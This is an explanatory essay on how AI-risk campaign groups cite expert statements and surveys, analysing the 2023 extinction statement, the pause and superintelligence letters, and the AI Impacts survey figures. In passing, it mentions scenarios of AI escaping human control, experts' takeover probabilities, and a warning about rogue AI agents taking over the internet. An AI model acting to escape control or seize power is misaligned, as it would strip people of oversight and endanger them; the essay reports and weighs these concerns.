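# Expert statements and surveys as evidence for AI risk activists

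## Why do AI protesters rely on experts, and on which ones?

Since 2023 a few small groups have campaigned against the development of the most capable AI systems because they believe such systems could kill everyone. They march, lobby, fast and sometimes chain doors shut. No official body has issued an agreed estimate of the danger, so the campaigners cite experts instead. One source is the extinction statement, a single sentence signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. They also cite surveys of AI researchers and public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people inside the AI companies. Their most recent source is the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the research.

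### The groups and their demands

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name comes from an open letter that March in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause in AI development. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI's main proposal (2024) is a worldwide halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group wants a treaty signed by every UN member state and an international agency, modelled on the one for atomic energy, that can approve or refuse large training runs. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires protesters to obey the law, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000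 in its first three years, across more than 15 countries. On 21 November 2026 about a thousand people marched to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) credits PauseAI with the turnout.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to go further by breaking the law nonviolently. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." In 2024 the two men started Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, which both have since left. Reichstadter said in *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed* that PauseAI opposes building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone can do it safely, while Stop AI opposes building it at all. Stop AI's members have repeatedly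 blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and in February 2025 they chained the doors shut. Three of them faced criminal charges over the protests.

PauseAI and Stop AI set nearly the same limit, at GPT-4 or about 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the number of arithmetic steps used to train it. Companies have since trained many models above that limit, so a demand that seemed in 2023 to concern future machines now covers products in everyday use. PauseAI would forbid new training runs above the limit unless someone can guarantee their safety, while Stop AI wants governments to destroy the models that already exist.

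The hunger strikes of 2025 were smaller but got more press. On 1 September Reichstadter, who by Morgan's account had left Stop AI the month before, began a fast outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to end the global race through international negotiation, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gives him the right to risk other people's lives. Within days Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if its competitors did the same, and ended his fast on medical advice after fainting.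 Neither company responded. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a new fast outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026.

ControlAI lobbies legislators for a complete ban on superintelligence. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 of them, and more than 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition, which treats superintelligence as a threat to national security (ControlAI, 2026).

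What these groups tell the public about the risk also has consequences. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect, who had joined their public online forums, had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of the groups.

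### Why they need someone else's word

Reichstadter relied on experts in his opening statement, posted as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. He wrote "Experts are warning us" and asked readers to take the warnings seriously. Trazzi used almost the same sentence in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*. Neither man gave his own technical argument there for why AI would kill people.

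AI protesters have good reasons to rely on experts. Campaigners against asbestos could point to people it had killed, but a protester who warns that AI could wipe out humanity is making a forecast with no earlier cases to extrapolate from. The argument rests on theory, analogies and the behaviour of today's much weaker systems, and most protesters are in no position to judge it. Some know a good deal about computers. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the three Stop AI defendants, taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Yet even Kaufmyn told reporters, in KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, of having learned at presentations that every human life was at stake. Specialists themselves disagree about whether a training method will give a machine goals that stay harmless once it is cleverer than its trainers, and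 a career in teaching programming does not equip someone to settle that question.

The protesters also ask other people to make sacrifices. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* concedes that "Pausing is costly", since companies would give up money and countries would give up power. Stop AI would go much further, eventually capping every neural network at 10¹² operations, a ten-trillionth of the first limit, and phasing out whatever exceeds the cap. It accepts that moving fast could bring down infrastructure, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". A hunger striker mostly risks his own health, but anyone who wants a government to close an industry owes a reason to the people who work in it or depend on it, including those who do not share the fear. The protesters' own fear is not enough of a reason for them, but the judgment of people who know the field might be.

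Stop AI cites experts, though one of its arguments seems not to need them. It argues that nobody should ever build a machine smarter than people, because no experiment could show that the machine will stay safe forever. But no experiment could show that of any technology, including many that nobody wants to ban. Stop AI therefore also needs a reason to think that this one is especially dangerous, and it cites experts for that.

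### Whose word they use

AI protest groups cite a short list of experts. ControlAI's campaign page begins with "Top AI experts say" and presents Bengio, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as the world's three most-cited AI researchers. It then lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An undated PauseAI flyer adds Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. KQED found that Stop AI's members often cite Hinton. For predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) will arrive, Stop AI relies on Elon Musk, Altman and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who have all led efforts to build it.

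Activists quote the people who build AI for a different purpose than they quote scientists. Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, "acknowledges" that the technology puts lives at risk. That wording treats Amodei's view as an admission and supports a charge of recklessness, which requires only that he believes in the danger and carries on regardless, even if he is wrong about it. The same remark is weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because someone who sells a technology may gain by making it sound powerful.

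Activists have most recently begun citing AI company staff below the top leadership. In September 2026, protesters gathered at Downing Street days after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) noted that experts disagreed about both the likelihood and the timing. A month later, the sign-up page for a national walkout in the United States, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, included a ">10%" remark under the heading "In their own words".

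### What each kind of source can show

The protesters lack a consensus assessment, a report in which officially mandated experts state what their field agrees on and how confident it is. Climate campaigners can cite the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which grades its main findings by confidence. No such report existed on AI risk in May 2023. No government had asked for one, and there were few settled findings to assess because the question concerned machines that nobody had yet built. PauseAI devoted its early protests to demanding an international summit. Governments held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, when the campaigners' citation habits were already well established.

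Expert statements and surveys are evidence of different things, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion. A signed statement shows who was willing to endorse it. In this case, the signers agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as it should be for pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability of extinction, and the list of signatures doesn't show how many people declined to sign or how many the organisers never asked.

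A synthesis report such as the International AI Safety Report sets out what the published literature supports, so it is the hardest of the four to dismiss as one person's opinion. It is also slow to produce, and where few studies exist, it can do little except describe the gap.

A warning from one informed person can be the richest source, because that person can give reasons and may have seen things that outsiders have not. It is also the easiest to cherry-pick, since a campaigner can always find the informed person who is most worried, and an opponent the one who is least. Such warnings often come with a number known as p(doom), the person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. PauseAI keeps a list of these on its website. Speakers often leave out what counts as doom and by when, which matters when comparing their estimates. KQED reports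 that Hinton put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20 per cent. Stop AI cites him as giving a 50 per cent chance that AI will try to take over the world within five to twenty years, and "kind of fifty fifty" on whether people survive. Hinton was answering different questions, since an attempted takeover could fail, so his figures could differ even if he had never changed his mind.

Other terms also vary in meaning. Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People could survive such a catastrophe, so a warning about loss of control is not necessarily a warning about extinction. OpenAI defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Stop AI defines it as a system that beats any one human in every domain, which is much harder than matching people at most intellectual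 work. A forecast that AGI is two years away may refer to any of these.

### Ten invented answers

A survey is the only one of the four that can show how opinion is spread across a field, including among people who never sign letters or talk to reporters. Its difficulty is that someone must boil the spread down to a figure. Suppose ten researchers give their probability that AI will cause human extinction, and the answers, in per cent, are these:

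0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5 per cent here, so the median is 5 per cent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, which is 163 divided by 10, or 16.3 per cent. If the most worried researcher had answered 30 per cent instead of 80, the mean would drop to 11.3 per cent and the median would stay the same.

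A protester can therefore report that the average expert sees about a one in six chance of extinction, an opponent can reply that the typical expert puts it at one in twenty, and both are describing the same ten people correctly. The mean weights all ten estimates equally, which suits someone who trusts the experts equally and needs a single probability to act on. Someone who suspects that the highest answers are careless will prefer the median. Neither figure shows that three of the ten put the risk at 1 per cent or less while two put it at 40 per cent or more, and that disagreement is arguably the main finding.

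The results also depend on who replies. If the two researchers who answered 0 had skipped the question because they found it silly, the median would have been 7.5 per cent and the mean 20.4, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The real surveys have far more respondents but the same two problems.

### Shared ground?

Some activist groups use expert opinion more honestly than others. PauseAI lists famous names in its flyer, but it also admits that "There is not complete consensus" and names Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, as someone who disagrees. It argues that ignoring the warning from those it lists would still be reckless. An opponent could accept every fact in that passage and still oppose a pause. Stop AI wants a new federal agency with expert-level technical knowledge, but it requires that the agency's members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve",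 which means choosing experts by their conclusion.

Do the expert sources offer factual claims that protesters and reasonable opponents can both accept as a starting point, or does each side quote the part that suits it?

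## What did the signers of the 2023 extinction statement agree to?

The signers of the extinction statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is 22 words long and has no accompanying report.

To mitigate a risk is to make it smaller, which safety research, compulsory testing, a treaty or a permanent ban might each do. A supporter of any one of these could sign without endorsing the others. "The risk of extinction" implies that some risk exists but does not specify its size, so someone who put it at one in ten thousand could sign. "From AI" does not specify a mechanism, so it covers both a machine that escapes human control and a person who uses AI to design a virus. The statement gives no date and does not distinguish today's systems from ones that nobody has built. The signers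 called the work "a" priority, one among several, and did not name anyone who should do it.

The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war in how much effort the problem deserves, not in how likely or deadly it is. Pandemics come several times a century, while no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so no third risk could be as likely as both. Neither would obviously kill everyone. Even the effort given to the two examples differs, since governments have built far more treaties and inspectorates around nuclear weapons than around disease.

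In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed to the world's cooperation against nuclear war and called for "the same level of effort" on future AI. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who signed the statement, recalled in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* thinking that people could surely put as much effort into AI risk as into future pandemics, a standard he called "a really low bar".

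### Why CAIS kept it short

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in the introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. CAIS wanted to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. Common knowledge is something that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. Two colleagues may both worry in private but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, until they see a public list with respected names on it. CAIS therefore needed wording that as many worried people as possible would accept, and each added detail would probably have reduced the number of signers.

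The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published two months before the extinction statement, was an example of how proposing a specific remedy can lose support. According to a news report reproduced on techyes, some experts thought the letter exaggerated the danger, while others accepted the danger but disliked the remedy.

CAIS's publicity went further than the statement itself. The headline of its press release put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the dangers, whereas the statement compares only their priority. Hendrycks told Australia's national broadcaster, the ABC, that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). Neither remark was in the statement that people signed. A 2025 CAIS newsletter described the letter more mildly and accurately as "acknowledging AI extinction risks".

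### Who signed

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day CAIS published it. Hinton and Bengio head the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, which made it hard to dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders. Sutskever, Legg, Russell and Norvig also signed, as did Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training machines by reward, and professors at Chinese universities.

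CAIS sorts the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Altman, Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. A leaflet that calls every signer an AI scientist is therefore wrong by CAIS's own labels.

Meta was the most conspicuous absence. CAIS noted that the company's leaders had not signed, and The Decoder pointed out that Yann LeCun had not signed either. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

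### Two letters that make demands

PauseAI took its name from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

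The pause letter raises concerns ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", but it never uses the word "extinction". The extinction statement does, but it doesn't call for a pause. A campaigner who says the signers called for a pause to prevent extinction is therefore combining two documents into a claim that neither one makes.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers of the pause letter on 29 March. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the number above 30,000 a year later, and the count on the letter's page has since reached 31,810. Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call for a pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

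On 22 October 2025 the same institute launched a shorter and in some ways stronger text. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Nobody has specified how to measure either condition or who would decide whether they had been met.

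The statement's target is also a little unclear. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the launch announcement, republished by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most cognitive tasks", which a machine could manage sooner. Stuart Russell, who signed, comments in the same announcement that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and presents it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. A campaigner can accurately write that Russell signed a call for a prohibition, but adding that he wants AI banned would go beyond what he signed and contradict his own account of it.

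AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers of the superintelligence statement at its launch. By that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000, and in 2026 its counter stood at 134,015. That is several hundred times the 2023 statement's total, but the two numbers measure different things because anyone can sign the superintelligence statement. An earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The total measures public support, and only the small share of signers who are experts provide expert evidence.

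Some people signed more than one of these texts. Bengio signed all three, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms his signature on the pause letter. Hinton and Russell signed both the extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter, according to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, but neither is among the leading names that CAIS lists for the extinction statement. Wozniak also signed the 2025 statement, but Hassabis and Amodei did not. The blog post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argued that Hassabis, Amodei and Musk had all said they would slow down or wanted more time, so their remarks were already close to the text.

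### Can a signature be cited for a pause or a ban?

The extinction statement can't be cited as support for a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who posts as thezvi and takes the danger very seriously, explained in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed the extinction statement and the 2025 statement but declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed. He calls the extinction statement "a very good sentence" and "very obviously not a pause". He also complains that opponents have for years used the pause letter to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must have wanted a pause in 2023. In his view, most of them did not. Activists who treat a signature on the extinction statement as support for a pause make the same mistake as those opponents.

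The company heads' later actions support the same reading. They signed in May 2023 and went on training larger models. In July 2026 Amodei and 1,170 other employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Several other signers of the extinction statement also signed it, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dawn Song, a leading researcher in computer security. *Pacing the Frontier* does not yet ask anyone to slow down, and Fortune (2026) described the tools as a way to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

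Two months later, some of them did ask for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei called for an immediate slowdown and warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". So a protester can now cite both men as supporting a slowdown, as long as the citation is to their September 2026 statements. It would still be wrong to cite them as supporting a halt, because Amodei added that progress "will still seem fast".

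CAIS has promised to deliver Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular video makers, to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. The petition explicitly calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which the 2023 statement did not.

The superintelligence statement supports more than the extinction statement does, but less than Stop AI or PauseAI wants. It describes how the prohibition could end, so its signers did not endorse a permanent ban. Mowshowitz reads it as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, which is much narrower than a limit at GPT-4. ControlAI's demand for a ban on superintelligence is closest to what the statement supports. The statement also won over some people who had refused earlier appeals. The blog post *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* gives the reasons of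 a couple who signed it after holding back from other "pause AI" campaigns.

Critics find even this demand too vague. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose objections Mowshowitz reports, argued that the signers had avoided the hard part. Ball expects that enforcing such a prohibition would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, and that a rule of "until proven safe" could block existing research long before anyone came near superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police. That seems right, and it matters for anyone drafting a law. But a signer who doesn't yet know how to stop something from being built can still hold that it shouldn't be, much as the people in Tegmark's example opposed child labour before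 it was defined.

A protester can argue honestly from the extinction statement to a pause, but only with extra premises. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on superintelligence, argues that even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field at once. Someone who accepts that, and who thinks the risk is at least 5 per cent, has a strong case for a pause. But the signers endorsed neither premise. Altman's signature supports the claim that the danger deserves attention from governments, but the protester still has to argue for both premises.

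### Signers who read it differently

Two days after CAIS published the statement, Schneier wrote that he did not think AI posed any risk of human extinction. He had signed because he grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a danger "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements. This is close to a retraction, though he did not announce that he was withdrawing his signature.

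The signers ranged from a man who saw no risk of extinction to Hendrycks, whose organisation wrote the statement and who thought disaster more likely than not. He put his p(doom) above 80 per cent in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It, up from about 20 per cent two years earlier. Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, also signed. He estimated a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

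This is the best evidence for the complaint that the statement is too vague to mean much. Readers of the book's page are urged to treat the signers' estimates as reports of an emergency from experts "throughout the field", but Schneier, at least, was not reporting one. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, critics whom Schneier quotes with approval, suspected that his case was common. They thought most signers believed that runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. They were guessing at what the signers believed, and three and a half years of rapid progress have made that belief harder to hold.

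CAIS defends the broad wording as the right way to show that people with different views share one concern. The statement does support the modest claim that hundreds of informed people were willing to sign a sentence mentioning both AI and extinction, and most of them presumably read it more carefully than Schneier did. But it is too vague to show that they agreed on a numerical estimate of the risk or on a policy.

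### Interested parties, present harms and missing refusals

Other critics questioned the signers' motives. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* collected several of these complaints on the day the statement was released and asked why people who think their work might end humanity don't "just stop". Its writer suspected that established companies would welcome regulation that kept newcomers out. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought the warning made the companies' product look powerful. Calo also thought companies benefited from directing attention to a far-fetched scenario, because guarding against a machine that somehow wakes up costs them little, while dealing with AI's effects on labour, privacy or the environment costs a lot.

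When told to "just stop," the companies usually cite competition. *Pacing the Frontier* refers to "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. That may well be true, but the blogger who wanted Hassabis and Amodei to sign the 2025 statement called it "an awfully convenient belief" for people who would rather continue. Suspicion about motives has continued since 2023. Berkowitz reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

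The suspicion weakens the chief executives' signatures but is a poor reason to discount the whole list. Calo granted that many signers were sincere. Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio, Russell and Barto were academics with much less to gain from a rise in AI stocks. Legg was already discussing the chance that advanced AI would wipe people out in 2011, when DeepMind was a new company with no products to promote. If an opponent distrusts the company heads, a protester can leave them out and still have a strong list.

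Many researchers who study the harm AI already does shared Calo's worry about distraction. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of large language models, called the statement "a wall of shame" and wanted concern to go to "real harms" done by companies. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that existing systems were deepening inequality and could help governments and firms undermine freedom, so these more urgent risks deserved more weight. CAIS had tried to forestall this criticism. In its press release, it called addressing the harms people already feel "crucial", and Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. But none of that is in the statement itself, which is what the newspapers printed. Neither Calo nor CAIS offered a measurement of whether the statement drew money or attention away from present harms. The pause letter, by contrast, raised both concerns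 and cited a paper Bender had co-written as part of its evidence of risk.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no count of the people who refused to sign. CAIS verified its signers by email or personal contact, but that shows only that the names are genuine. The list also doesn't show whether opinion has changed. CAIS wrote of a "growing number" of concerned experts, but a list that people can join at any time will grow even if the field is becoming calmer, because signers who change their minds stay on it unless they ask to be removed. Mowshowitz, who thinks many people have become worse on AI risk since 2023, suggested asking the signers to reaffirm the statement.

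None of this weakens the claim CAIS set out to establish, which is that some serious scientists feared extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio's signatures were enough to show that in 2023, however many others had refused to sign. But their names would be on the list whether 5 or 95 per cent of AI researchers agreed with them, so a claim about "most experts" needs evidence from a survey.

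## What did the most cited survey of AI researchers find?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to about 16 per cent. Respondents disagreed about whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

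AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. The 2024 results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, when Grace answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so people still quote the answers from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported those answers as a preprint. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025. Peer review adds some assurance about the methods, but the opinions were two years old by then.

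### How AI Impacts ran the survey

AI Impacts compiled a list of researchers who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for about 20,000 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Because it surveyed a fixed list of people, it could calculate the response rate, which was 15 per cent (2,778 people).

The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. In a trial, the team offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The team estimated that a typical respondent took 16 minutes to complete the questionnaire.

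The survey software gave each respondent a random subset of the questions and, on several subjects, one of several wordings chosen at random. Because of this random assignment, the groups that saw different wordings should have held similar views, so a clear difference between their answers suggests that the wording mattered.

Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because the others received a different version. This has caused some confusion about how many people skipped the question. AI Impacts says that 95 per cent of respondents answered one of the three versions.

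### Four questions about catastrophe

Each respondent received one of the first three questions below, and everyone received the fourth.

| What AI Impacts asked for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
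| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fourth question, respondents had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

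Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines made the median of widely varying answers sound like a shared opinion. On the fourth question, about 42 per cent of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5 per cent, while one in ten put it at 25 per cent or more.

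The answers to the first two questions are somewhat inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the people asked about losing control gave a higher median and a higher mean. No one saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but a gap of 3.2 points between the means would seldom arise by chance in groups this large. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine, so the 19.4 per cent mean, which Stop AI quotes, is a poor choice for stating the overall risk.

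The form of the question also affected the answers. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9 per cent, compared with 14 to 19 per cent on the other questions, which nearly the same people answered. One likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, so anyone who gave 80 to the worst had only 20 left for the other four. A campaigner who says that the average researcher sees a one in six chance of catastrophe is quoting a real result, but the average was about one in eleven when respondents had to weigh the good outcomes at the same time. The median varied less, and was 5 per cent on three of the four questions.

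About 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. An opponent who quotes the 68 per cent as proof that researchers aren't worried has therefore misread it.

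Respondents were no gloomier about the outcome of AI in 2023 than in 2022, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years hardly changed. But the year by which respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

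### What the researchers wanted done

Seventy per cent of respondents thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. This has the clearest support in the survey of anything campaigners ask for, and people who oppose a pause can accept it too. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI. Its examples ranged from long-term existential risk to making algorithms easier to interpret, so the 70 per cent did not all have extinction in mind.

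The answers on speed are much less useful to protesters who want a halt. AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Only 4.8 per cent chose "much slower" and 29.9 per cent "somewhat slower", while 26.9 per cent chose the current speed, 22.8 per cent "somewhat faster" and 15.6 per cent "much faster". In total, 34.7 per cent chose slower progress and 38.4 per cent chose faster.

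For this question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the usual worry that a careful company or country would fall behind its rivals, yet fewer than one in twenty respondents wanted progress to be much slower. The survey did not offer "stop" as an option, so we can't tell from it how many would have backed a pause, but these answers make it unlikely that a majority would have. It would also be wrong to report that researchers wanted to speed up, since more than 60 per cent did not.

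This 2023 split over speed may well be out of date, so it would be a mistake to quote it as what researchers think today. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. The new survey may have asked different people a different question, so comparing its result with the 34.7 per cent does not show how many researchers changed their minds.

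Another result is awkward for protesters. AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 10.7 per cent of respondents answered "almost entirely" and another 44 per cent "to a large extent". Grace and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have been thinking of the general public. The question did not separate the fear of extinction from the fear of losing a job, so it is hard to know which concerns respondents thought were mistaken. Some respondents very probably believed both that the public misunderstands AI and that AI is dangerous, since more than half blamed misunderstandings and more than half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

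Respondents took the technical argument for worry fairly seriously. The team summarised Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI system could carry out a request exactly as worded and still produce a result nobody wanted. Of the respondents, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, whereas a hunger striker probably would.

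### Did worried researchers reply more often?

The 15 per cent response rate is low but not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 per cent, with an expected rate of about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later, larger University College London survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4 per cent. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. If most of the 85 per cent who didn't respond were unworried, the true median could be well below 5 per cent.

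Grace's best reply is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment. These people are unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire out of anxiety about it. When AI Impacts asked everyone how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, this group answered "a little" or "very little", and only 10.3 per cent of all respondents answered "a great deal".

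That is strong evidence that highly worried respondents did not produce the 5 per cent median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which depends on the minority who gave very high answers. Respondents who had thought a lot about the matter had a median of 9 per cent, so if they were overrepresented, they would have pushed the mean up.

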